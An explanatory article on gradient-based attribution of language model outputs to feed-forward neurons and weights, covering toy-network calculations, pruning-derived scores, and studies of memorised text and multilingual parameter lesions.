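# Gradient-based attribution of language model outputs to feed-forward parameters, and the neuron empirical gradient

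## What does it mean to trace an output to a model's parameters?

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network a given output depends on. A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of parameters (or weights), which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An attribution method takes one number from that computation, such as the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is", and scores how much each internal part contributes to it. Gradient-based methods calculate these scores from derivatives, which measure how much the chosen number would change if the part changed slightly. Researchers use the scores to look for the parts responsible for a remembered fact, a leak of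 private data or a skill such as recognising paraphrases, often hoping to edit or remove it.

One can attribute a model's output to features of the input, to examples in the training data or to components of the model (Zhang, Han et al., 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). Tracing an output to parameters is component attribution, and much of the work on it concerns feed-forward layers. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) shift the output of a single neuron in such a layer by known amounts, record the probability of the right token each time, and fit a line to the results. The slope of that line is the neuron empirical gradient, which they introduced as a measured counterpart to the derivative.

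### The feed-forward layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately. The layers are connected by the residual stream, a running vector kept for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. A layer "reads" the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries and "writes" to it by adding a vector. After the last block, a matrix turns the stream into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

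The feed-forward layer reads and writes through its neurons. Neuron *i* has a vector of input weights *kᵢ* and a vector of output weights *vᵢ*, both as long as the stream vector *x*. The layer takes the dot product of *x* with *kᵢ* and passes it through a nonlinear function *f*, classically ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, *aᵢ* = *f*(*x* · *kᵢ*). The layer then scales each neuron's output weights by its activation and adds everything up:

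FF(*x*) = *a₁v₁* + *a₂v₂* + … + *aₙvₙ*

The layer adds this sum to the residual stream. Many models also include constant bias terms, and nearly all rescale *x* first, but neither affects the explanation here.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret the formula as a kind of memory, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text and its output weights are the value that a match retrieves. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 65,536 in total. Its stream was 1,024 numbers wide, so each neuron had 2,048 weights. They showed graduate students the 25 training passages that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons, and the students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text ending in a time range, and another to text about television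 shows. These layers also attract interest because of their size. Geva and colleagues calculate that they hold two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, since a block with a stream of width *d* has 8*d*² parameters in its feed-forward layer and 4*d*² in attention.

Most current models use a gated version of the layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the one input matrix with two and multiplied their results together. In the variant called SwiGLU, each neuron has a gate vector besides its input and output vectors, and its activation is

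*a* = Swish(*x* · *w*gate) × (*x* · *w*in)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. To pay for the third matrix, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third. The gated model still predicted held-out text a little better than the ReLU one, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 (lower is better), a success for which he gave no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. Readers of code will meet the three matrices as the gate, up and down projections, the names in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

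Gating matters for attribution because it affects the sign of a neuron's activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a SwiGLU activation can be strongly negative, whereas a ReLU activation never is. The same SwiGLU neuron may therefore add its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. This makes "more of this neuron" ambiguous, because raising an activation from −3 to −2 increases its value but reduces the size of the neuron's contribution.

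### Target functions

A model outputs a long list of probabilities, so taking a derivative requires choosing a single number to differentiate, called the target function, *F*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, mentions a logit, a margin (the difference between two logits) and the loss (the model's prediction error) as common choices. For factual recall, *F* is usually the probability of the right answer. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses this probability for fill-in-the-blank sentences like the one about Dublin, and Zhao and colleagues use it for single-token answers.

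The choice of *F* affects which neurons look important. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, study multiple-choice questions and object to measuring the right answer's probability against the whole vocabulary. By that measure, a neuron that raises the probability of all four option letters looks helpful, even though it doesn't help the model separate right answers from wrong ones. They instead define *F* as the probability of the correct option among the four. Using the difference between two logits guards against the same error, because anything that raises both equally cancels out. An attribution score therefore applies to a particular *F* and a particular input, and a neuron that matters a great deal for one target may be irrelevant to another.

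### A toy network

This example uses a layer small enough to work through by hand, with a two-number stream and three ReLU neurons, A, B and C. The input is *x* = (1, 2).

| Neuron | Input weights | Dot product with *x* | Activation | Output weights | Vector written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |
| C | (1, −1) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

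The layer's output is the sum of the last column, (6, 4). We treat the two numbers as the logits of two competing tokens and define *F* as the first minus the second, which is the dot product of the output with the readout vector (1, −1). Then *F* = 6 − 4 = 2, so the model gives the first token a higher probability than the second.

C is inactive on this input because ReLU turned its −1 into zero. This is common; Geva and colleagues found that only 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. As a simplification, *F* here is computed from the layer's output alone, whereas in a real transformer the input stays in the residual stream. Adding *x* back would give (7, 6) and a readout of 1.

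### The gradient and the backward pass

The derivative of *F* with respect to a number inside the model is the change in *F* per unit change in that number, for a vanishingly small change with everything else upstream held fixed. If the derivative is 0.3, raising the number by 0.01 raises *F* by about 0.003. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for many numbers. It is called a weight gradient when the numbers are parameters and an activation gradient when they are neuron activations.

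Computing *F* from the input, as in the table above, is a forward pass. A backward pass starts at *F* and works towards the input, multiplying local derivatives by the chain rule. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains that, for ordinary layers, the derivative of one unit with respect to an earlier one is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinearities along it. This formula excludes layers that multiply two signals together. A gated neuron does multiply two signals, so it also needs the product rule, which standard software applies automatically. Training uses the same procedure with the loss as *F* and then changes the weights to reduce the loss, whereas attribution uses only the derivatives and leaves the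 weights unchanged.

Gradients are attractive because they require much less computation than switching off neurons one at a time. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all 65,536 neurons in the model Geva and colleagues studied, while switching off each neuron separately would take 65,536 forward passes for every prompt.

### Nudging, removing and storing

People who ask which part of a model is responsible for an output may want to know what changing that part slightly would do, what removing it would do, or where training stored the information. A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another.

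The gradient gives the exact rate at which the output changes as each parameter changes, at the model's current parameter values. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) concludes that plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to an input feature but are unsuitable for measuring how much the feature contributed.

To measure the effect of removing a component, researchers intervene by replacing its value with zero, an average or its value on another input. They then run the model again and compare *F* before and after. Replacing the value with zero or an average is called ablation. The measured effect depends on the replacement, because removal is undefined until one is specified.

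Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how much the two answers can differ. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives the contribution in a linear model like this one, but can fail to do so in a nonlinear model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, so the product is also zero, even though removing the input would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

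It is harder to identify where a model stores information. A neuron may only pass on information held elsewhere, and removing it could still spoil the answer. Dai and colleagues present the storage of facts in feed-forward layers as a hypothesis, and they look for neurons that "express" a fact. A memory may also have no single location. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a model's verbatim memory of a whole paragraph is not encoded at one point, and depends on many triggers entangled with its general language ability. The same paper notes a mismatch in earlier research on memorised text. One group found larger gradients in the lower layers, while another reduced memorisation by switching off attention in the highest layers. These findings can both be true, since the first concerns sensitivity and the second the effect of removal, but neither establishes where the text is stored.

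Testing a claim about storage directly requires a case where the location is known beforehand. Chang and colleagues built such a test, called INJ, in 2024. They kept it separate from a second test, DEL, which removes the neurons a method has picked and checks what the model forgets. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the methods in their study could pinpoint neurons that contribute to a memorised sequence, but that removing those neurons often damaged the memory of other sequences too.

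### Which units can have a score

A derivative exists for nearly every number in the model, so one can choose which unit to score. In the toy layer, one could score each of the twelve weights, each of the three neurons, or the layer as a whole. Real methods also differ in the unit they score. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares methods including WAGLE, which is designed to find the individual weights that matter most for making a model unlearn something, and DEPN, which scores each neuron for its part in leaking private information. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also includes whole weight matrices and attention heads as units.

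Neurons are a popular but contested choice of intermediate size. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer features from sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a much larger set of units, few of them active at once. The advantage may be small, since *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that feed-forward neurons are almost as easy to interpret.

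In machine learning, *w* normally stands for a weight, but Dai and colleagues use it for a neuron's activation and differentiate the answer's probability with respect to that activation. Li and colleagues still use this notation in 2026, writing "*w* = 0" to mean silencing a neuron. These formulas are therefore activation gradients, though they can be mistaken for weight gradients. If *w* changes with the prompt, it is an activation, because parameters stay fixed across prompts. Zhao and colleagues avoid the letter but call the activation gradient from the backward pass the "computational gradient".

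Attributing an output to activations is closely related to attributing it to parameters. The layer multiplies each activation by the neuron's output weights, so setting the activation to zero at every position has the same effect as setting all of those weights to zero. Small changes to activations and weights correspond less closely. An activation is one number at one position, whereas a neuron in the model of Geva and colleagues has 2,048 weights, which are shared across all positions and prompts, and a backward pass returns a separate derivative for each weight.

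## How do weight gradients become a score for a neuron?

Ranking neurons requires combining each neuron's many weight derivatives into a single number. The chain rule determines the derivatives, but how to combine them is a choice, and two reasonable methods can rank the same neurons in opposite orders.

### The derivatives

A neuron has input weights *k* and output weights *v*. At token position *t*, its input is the stream vector *xₜ*, its activation is *aₜ* = *f*(*xₜ* · *k*), and it adds *aₜv* to the layer's output. The backward pass computes the vector *gₜ*, the gradient of *F* with respect to the layer's output at that position. This gradient accounts for all downstream effects on *F*, including those through later attention layers.

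Suppose one output weight rises by a small amount ε. The matching entry of the layer's output changes by *aₜ*ε, and *F* changes by *aₜ*ε times the matching entry of *gₜ*. The neuron uses the same weights at every position, so the changes add up. Writing Σₜ for a sum over positions:

∂*F*/∂*v* = Σₜ *aₜgₜ*

Input weights need an extra step, because they affect *F* only through the activation. Raising the activation by one unit adds *v* to the layer's output, so the activation gradient is ∂*F*/∂*aₜ* = *v* · *gₜ*. Raising an input weight changes the dot product *xₜ* · *k* in proportion to the matching entry of *xₜ*, and the slope of the nonlinearity, *f*′, determines how much of that change reaches the activation. Multiplying the pieces gives:

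∂*F*/∂*k* = Σₜ (*v* · *gₜ*) *f*′(*xₜ* · *k*) *xₜ*

A ReLU has slope 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so positions where the neuron is inactive add nothing to either sum.

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) derives both formulas in matrix form and shows that, for a prompt of *n* tokens, the gradient of a feed-forward matrix has rank at most *n*. The output-weight gradients of thousands of neurons are therefore all weighted sums of the same *n* vectors *gₜ*. In the last layer, when *F* concerns only the next token, there is just one such vector, because only the final position can still affect the prediction.

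In the toy network there is one position, and *g* is the readout vector (1, −1). The derivatives are:

| Neuron | Activation | Activation gradient | Output-weight gradient | Input-weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | (2, −2) | (1, 2) |
| B | 4 | 0 | (4, −4) | (0, 0) |
| C | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

B's activation gradient is zero because B adds the same amount to both logits, so its activation doesn't affect the difference between them. C would raise *F* if it were active, but its weights get no gradient while ReLU holds its activation at zero.

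### Combining them into one number

The simplest score is the norm (length) of the gradient vector, one of the two standard choices that Zhang and colleagues list. Over the output weights, the norm is 2.83 for A, 5.66 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first, although it contributes nothing to *F*.

With one position, the norm equals the size of the activation times the length of *g*. Every neuron in the layer shares the same *g*, so the score ranks neurons by how active they are, whatever the choice of *F*. The same is true in the last layer of a real model. In earlier layers *F* has some influence, because the *gₜ* differ between positions, but the neuron's output weights are still not in the sum. A norm over the input weights has nearly the opposite fault, since it depends on the activation gradient and hardly at all on how active the neuron is. It scores A at 2.24 and B at 0, which reverses the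 ranking.

B's large gradient is correct. Raising B's first output weight from 1 to 1.1 lifts *F* from 2 to 2.4, while the same change to A lifts it only to 2.2. B is therefore the better choice for someone looking for a weight to edit, but not for someone asking which neuron produced the answer, who needs a score that estimates the effect of removing a neuron.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives such an estimate. If *F* were a straight line in the weight *w*, setting *w* to zero would lower *F* by exactly *w* times the slope. For a curved *F* this is a first-order Taylor approximation:

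*F*(*w*) − *F*(0) ≈ *w* × ∂*F*/∂*w*

Summing these products over each neuron's output weights gives 1 × 2 + 0 × (−2) = 2 for A, 1 × 4 + 1 × (−4) = 0 for B, and 0 for C. These estimates are exact because the toy *F* is linear in the output weights. Removing A takes *F* from 2 to 0, and removing B leaves it at 2. In a real model, later layers make *F* nonlinear in these weights, so the estimate can be poor. One remedy is integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline.

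Other methods square the derivatives. If *F* is the log-probability of an output drawn from the model's own predictions, averaging each weight's squared derivative over many texts gives the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Like the gradient norm, the diagonal entries measure sensitivity, in this case how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in each weight. Multiplying an entry by *w*²/2 estimates the damage from deleting the weight *w*, under assumptions that hold best near the end of training.

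A further group of scores follows the model through training. The simplest of these, according to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), is the total change in a weight over the whole of training. A more recent version adds up the absolute gradient over all training steps and multiplies the sum by the size of the weight:

|*w*| × Σ |∂*L*/∂*w*|

Here *L* is the training loss and the sum runs over steps. A weight scores highly if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it at many steps. The score discards the sign, so it doesn't show whether a weight helps or hurts.

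For the toy network, the scores over output weights compare with the true effect of removal as follows:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2.83 | 5.66 | 0 |
| Sum of weight × gradient, signed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute weight × gradient | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weight × gradient | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| Actual fall in *F* on removal | 2 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the signed score is also an activation score

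The signed products have a property that makes the detour through weights unnecessary. Substituting the formula for the output-weight gradient into the sum and changing the order of the terms gives:

*v* · ∂*F*/∂*v* = *v* · Σₜ *aₜgₜ* = Σₜ *aₜ*(*v* · *gₜ*) = Σₜ *aₜ* × ∂*F*/∂*aₜ*

The left side is weight times gradient, summed over the neuron's output weights. The right side is activation times activation gradient, summed over token positions. The two sides are equal for any nonlinearity. In the toy network, the right side is 2 × 1 = 2 for A, 4 × 0 = 0 for B and 0 × 1 = 0 for C, which matches the table.

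*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves this identity and extends it to the input side. For ReLU, and any other function that satisfies *f*(*z*) = *f*′(*z*) × *z*, summing the products over a neuron's input weights (and its bias, if it has one) gives the same number. For A, the input sum is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which matches the output sum. Adding the two sums would count the neuron twice, since removing it only requires zeroing one side.

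This holds only partly for gated neurons. A SwiGLU activation is proportional to its input vector, so the sums over the output and input weights still agree. The gate vector passes through Swish, which lacks the required property, so the sum over the gate weights differs. For instance, when the gate's dot product is −2, Swish gives −0.24, but its slope times −2 gives +0.18. The gate sum then has the opposite sign to the neuron's first-order contribution. Adding up weight scores over all three vectors of a gated neuron therefore includes a quantity that does not estimate the effect of removing the neuron.

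Normalisation can also break this identity. Tanaka and colleagues show that when batch normalisation directly follows the input weights, the products of each weight and its gradient sum to zero, because rescaling the weights no longer affects the output. Most language models instead normalise the input to the feed-forward layer, so the identity still holds for each neuron.

The identity saves a great deal of computation because the signed score of a whole neuron needs only activation gradients, not weight gradients. The model of Geva and colleagues has about 134 million weights in its feed-forward neurons but only 65,536 activations per position. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) still lists computing and storing weight gradients as a major burden of first-order methods.

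The identity no longer holds if we take absolute values before summing. Deleting one of B's output weights would lower *F* by 4 and deleting the other would raise it by 4, so each weight's score is correct on its own. Deleting both leaves *F* unchanged, but the absolute values sum to 8. Pruning methods often use this sum anyway. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes computing "Taylor importance" by averaging each weight's gradient over a dataset, multiplying it by the weight, and summing the absolute values of these products over the neuron.

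Averaging gradients over data can be a reason to take absolute values before summing. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) multiplied each weight in a group by its gradient, then compared squaring the sum of these products with summing their individual squares. For large groups, the squared sum correlated very poorly with the measured effect of removing the group. Molchanov and colleagues attribute this to the average gradient approaching zero as training converges, which leaves little signal in the sum. Their result applies to the training loss averaged over batches of data. It doesn't justify absolute values when *F* is the probability of one answer to one prompt, because the gradient of *F* need not be close to zero.

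Averaging the signed products over prompts preserves the identity because both sides are sums. The order of operations can matter, however, if the score also involves another operation, such as taking absolute values. If a neuron contributes +2 on one prompt and −2 on another, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 2. Standard software sums weight gradients over all prompts in a batch and all token positions in each prompt, so opposite contributions cancel before absolute values are taken. Activation scores avoid this because the software keeps a separate value for each prompt and position.

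Averaging the two factors separately can give a nonzero score to a neuron whose contribution is zero on every prompt. For example, a neuron might have activation 4 and activation gradient 0 on one prompt, and activation 0 and activation gradient 1 on another. Its contribution is zero on both, but its average activation times its average gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

### The same function with different gradients

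Another defect of gradient norms is that rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change them without changing the model's behaviour. For any positive number *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* × ReLU(*z*), so if we multiply a neuron's input weights by *c* and divide its output weights by *c*, the neuron still writes the same vector for every input. The output-weight gradient is proportional to the activation, so it is multiplied by *c*. The input-weight gradient is proportional to the output weights, so it is divided by *c*.

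With *c* = 10, neuron A has input weights (10, 5), output weights (0.1, 0) and an activation of 20. It still writes (2, 0), and the model's outputs are unchanged. But its output-weight gradient is now (20, −20), with a norm of 28.3, which ranks A above B. The norm of its input-weight gradient has fallen from 2.24 to 0.22.

Weight times gradient does not have this problem, because the weight shrinks by the same factor as its gradient grows. The product for A remains 0.1 × 20 = 2. The product's absolute value and square are equally stable, as is the size of a weight times its absolute gradient when both come from the same fixed model. Weight size alone and the Fisher diagonal do not have this stability.

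In a SwiGLU neuron, *c* can even be negative if it scales the input vector but not the gate. Setting *c* = −1 flips the signs of the neuron's activations and output weights without changing the function the model computes. The sign of such a neuron's activation is therefore partly due to chance in training. The activation gradient also flips, so its product with the activation keeps its sign.

Training settles on one particular scaling of the weights, so gradient norms within a model are not random. They may still be useful for choosing which weights to fine-tune, because fine-tuning starts from the weights as they are. But the model would behave the same under other scalings that give different gradient norms, which limits their value as evidence of what a neuron contributes.

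### From pruning to attribution

Most of these scores come from pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller. Mozer and Smolensky proposed the oldest, a neuron score, in *Skeletonization* (1988). It measures the relevance of individual units, both to understand a network and to trim it. Reed and Marks explain the method in *Neural Smithing* (1999). A unit's relevance is the error without the unit minus the error with it. To avoid testing every unit, they multiply each unit's activity by a gate, normally 1, and differentiate the error with respect to the gate. By the chain rule, that derivative is the activation times the activation gradient.

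Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), used second derivatives to score individual weights. They reasoned that a fully trained network is at a minimum of its training error, where the gradient is zero and so is the first-order estimate of the effect of deleting a weight. They therefore estimated the rise in error from the next term of the Taylor series, *hw*²/2, where *w* is the weight and *h* is the second derivative of the error with respect to it. They ignored interactions between weights, because even their network of about 2,600 parameters had 6.5 million second derivatives. On handwritten digits, the sum of the scores predicted the actual rise in error well until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30 per cent. After that the predictions became less accurate, partly because the neglected interactions began to matter. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order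 derivatives for network pruning*, included the interactions and reported that pruning by weight size and Optimal Brain Damage both often remove the wrong weights.

First-order scores returned once researchers stopped evaluating them at a minimum. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, pruned networks before training. They multiplied every weight *w* by a switch *c* and differentiated the loss with respect to *c* at *c* = 1. This gives *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, and their score is its absolute value divided by the total over all weights. They point out that it measures the effect of a proportional change in the weight, while the ordinary gradient measures the effect of an additive one. This is also why rescaling doesn't change it. They criticise the earlier scores for depending on the scale of the weights. For the ReLU rescaling described above, that criticism applies to weight size used as a score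 but not to Optimal Brain Damage, because *h* grows as fast as *w*² shrinks.

*MoreauPruner* (2024) notes that the text people use to compute pruning scores for large language models usually lies outside the training data, so the model is not at a minimum for that text and the gradient is not zero. It also warns that small changes to the weights can change the gradients enough to make the pruning unstable. In attribution, the model is even further from a minimum, because *F* is normally a particular answer's probability or logit difference, which training never optimised by itself.

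The Fisher diagonal became widely known through elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for teaching a network several tasks in sequence. The method uses the diagonal to identify weights that matter for an old task and penalises changes to them while the network learns a new one. Molchanov and colleagues later connected the diagonal with pruning by showing that the squared derivative with respect to a unit's gate, averaged over data, estimates a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for the gates. They also provide some of the best evidence that first-order scores can work. On image classifiers, their scores had a rank correlation above 93 per cent with the measured effect of removing a filter (the equivalent of a neuron in such networks).

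Pruning research also found that weights are hard to compare across layers. Tanaka and colleagues prove that in simple ReLU networks, the signed products add up to the same total in every layer. A larger layer divides this total among more weights, so its average weight scores lower, and a method that deletes the lowest-scoring weights in the whole network can remove the largest layer entirely. The proof does not cover attention, but it is a reason to be suspicious of any single ranking of weights from matrices of very different sizes.

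By 2022, researchers were also using the same pruning formulas to explain networks. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applied the SNIP score to image models to extract the small subnetwork behind a chosen feature. Explanation has a different standard of success from pruning, where a score is good enough if the smaller network still performs well, even if it ranks the important weights in the wrong order.

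### Paragraphs a model knows by heart

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that memorised text produces larger gradients in lower layers, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers and public training data. They counted a paragraph as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. Of 13,450 paragraphs, 442 were memorised. The non-memorised group contained the 12,422 paragraphs for which the model got at most the first 10 of those 50 tokens right.

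*F* was the loss on the last 50 tokens. The score for each component, such as a feed-forward matrix or one attention head's value matrix, was the largest absolute gradient of any single weight in it, averaged over 50 paragraphs of each kind. Gradients were smaller overall for memorised paragraphs. The analysis by Katz and colleagues explains this, because the backward pass for this loss starts from the right token's output vector multiplied by (probability − 1), which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of that token. The distribution across layers distinguished the two kinds of paragraph, with relatively more gradient in the lower layers for memorised ones and in the higher layers for non-memorised ones.

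They then changed the target to one that penalises both reciting a memorised paragraph and any change to the model's behaviour on other paragraphs. The value matrix of one attention head in layer 1 stood out. A score based on a maximum favours large matrices, which have more chances of containing an extreme value, but that bias cannot explain this result because each feed-forward matrix in the model has 48 times as many weights as that head's value matrix.

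As a test, they fine-tuned only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps, to make the model forget memorised text. This worked at least as well as tuning every weight and did less damage to the other paragraphs. Tuning a random 0.1 per cent failed. The scores therefore identify effective places to intervene, but this nearly follows from the definition of a gradient, since moving the weights with the largest gradients changes the target fastest. The result is weaker evidence that the paragraphs are stored in those weights. When Stoehr and colleagues copied activations between runs instead, the results pointed to other components.

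### Scoring every parameter by language

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, applied an accumulated score to far larger models. They studied six base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, to learn whether a model handles different languages with shared or separate parameters, and whether this organization corresponds to anything in the brain.

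They fine-tuned every model separately on English, Chinese and French books, including *Jane Eyre*, *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Les Misérables*. In each run, they summed the absolute gradient of every parameter over the training steps and multiplied the total by the parameter's size, which gave each parameter one score per language. The sum of the three scores defined a shared "core". For the language-specific sets, they converted the scores to percentile ranks and subtracted the higher of the other two languages' ranks from the rank for the language in question. They then set the top 1 per cent of each set to zero, choosing the same share from each layer and matrix type to avoid comparing weights across matrices of different sizes.

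Zeroing the core destroyed the models' language ability. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on a standard English test set rose from 6.75 to about 3.79 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The internal representations of the three languages, which had formed separate clusters, merged. Zeroing a language-specific set did much less harm and left the clusters separate.

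The brain data came from 112 native speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in an fMRI scanner for about 100 minutes. Cui and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each person's brain activity from the language model's final-layer representations of the same text. Zeroing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60.32 per cent. The language-specific lesions had smaller effects, which were strongest when the lesion matched the listener's language. English and French lesions also affected each other's speakers more than they affected Chinese speakers.

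The language-specific results are more informative. A perplexity of 3.79 million is far worse than guessing uniformly among Qwen2.5's roughly 150,000 tokens, and a model in that state would probably predict very little about anything. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general damage could account for part of the drop in brain prediction, and propose varying the share of deleted weights and comparing lesions that do equal harm to language modelling. Their control, zeroing weights at random, shows that the choice of weights matters. It doesn't show that the gradients improved that choice, because the score also includes the size of the weight, and a random sample consists mostly of ordinary-sized weights. Zeroing the largest 1 per cent by size alone would have tested what the gradients added.

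The study also shows little about neurons, because it scores individual weights. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the selected attention weights were concentrated in a few heads, while the selected feed-forward weights were more spread out. Getting a list of neurons from these scores would require choosing how to add them up, and the scores no longer have signs to show which contributions cancel.

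## How does this differ from scoring neurons by their activations?

A model computes every neuron's activation while processing a prompt, so ranking neurons by activation requires no backward pass. These forward-only scores are simple and popular. Their main weakness is that a neuron can be very active without affecting the output in question, like neuron B in the toy network.

### Activation size

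The simplest score that needs only a forward pass is the size of the activation, |*a*|. But a very active neuron may have tiny output weights, so a common alternative is |*a*| × ‖*v*‖, the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Here ‖*v*‖ is the norm of the neuron's output weights.

In the toy network, with *F* as the first logit minus the second, these scores compare with the gradient-based ones as follows:

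| Score | A | B | C | Top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 2 | 4 | 0 | B |
| Activation size × output norm | 2 | 5.66 | 0 | B |
| Activation gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| Activation × gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |

The first two scores don't depend on *F*, so they rank B first for any target. The gradient changes with the target. If *F* were the second logit alone, the activation gradients would be 0, 1 and −1, and activation times gradient would be 0 for A and 4 for B.

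Activation size is the right score for finding which neurons respond most strongly to a text. Geva and colleagues used it to collect the passages that most strongly activated each neuron. The activation gradient suits steering the model by changing activations. C is as good as A for that purpose, because raising C's activation from 0 to 1 would raise *F* by 1, even though C contributes nothing to the present answer. Activation times gradient identifies A, the only neuron whose removal would change *F*.

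Activation times gradient is also more stable than either of its factors. The tenfold rescaling of A described earlier doesn't change the model's outputs, but afterwards A ranks above B by activation size and below C by activation gradient. Activation times gradient stays the same, as does activation times output norm.

### Projecting neurons onto the vocabulary

A forward-only score can account for the target token if it uses the direction of the output weights as well as their length. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's final matrix, which normally turns the residual stream into logits, shows which tokens the neuron promotes directly. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) gives the example of a GPT-2 neuron whose top tokens are countries, including Chile, Finland and Ireland.

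They use a four-token vocabulary to show why the target's own logit is not enough. The stream gives logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first token has a probability of 3 per cent. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises this to 20 per cent. Adding 6 to the first and 4 to the others has the same effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But doubling the original neuron's activation, which adds 6 and 2, raises the probability to 64 per cent. The effect therefore depends on how active the neuron is, how much more it raises the target's logit than the others, and what the stream already contains.

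Yu and Ananiadou's score, the log-probability increase, includes all of these:

log *p*(*w* | *h* + *av*) − log *p*(*w* | *h*)

Here *w* is the target token and *h* is the stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output. Each probability comes from applying the final matrix and softmax directly to the stream, skipping all later layers. In the toy network, *h* is the input (1, 2), which gives the first token a probability of 0.27. Adding A's vector changes the stream to (3, 2) and the probability to 0.73, so A scores 1. Adding B's vector changes the stream to (5, 6) but leaves the probability at 0.27, so B scores 0. C also scores 0.

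The log-probability increase is closely related to activation times gradient. If the neuron's vector is small, the increase is approximately the activation times the derivative of log *p*(*w* | *h*) with respect to the activation. This derivative includes only the neuron's direct effect on the output, whereas a backward pass through the full model also includes its effects on later layers. However, the log-probability increase captures the curvature of the softmax, which a single derivative misses.

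Yu and Ananiadou chose log-probability because the probability itself changes very little until late in the model. They moved from a prompt's initial vector to its final one in 60 equal steps and recorded both quantities. The log-probability rose roughly linearly over the first 40 steps, while the probability did so only in the last 20. As a result, scoring by the increase in probability selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31 of Llama-7B, while scoring by the increase in log-probability also selected some from layer 17 onwards.

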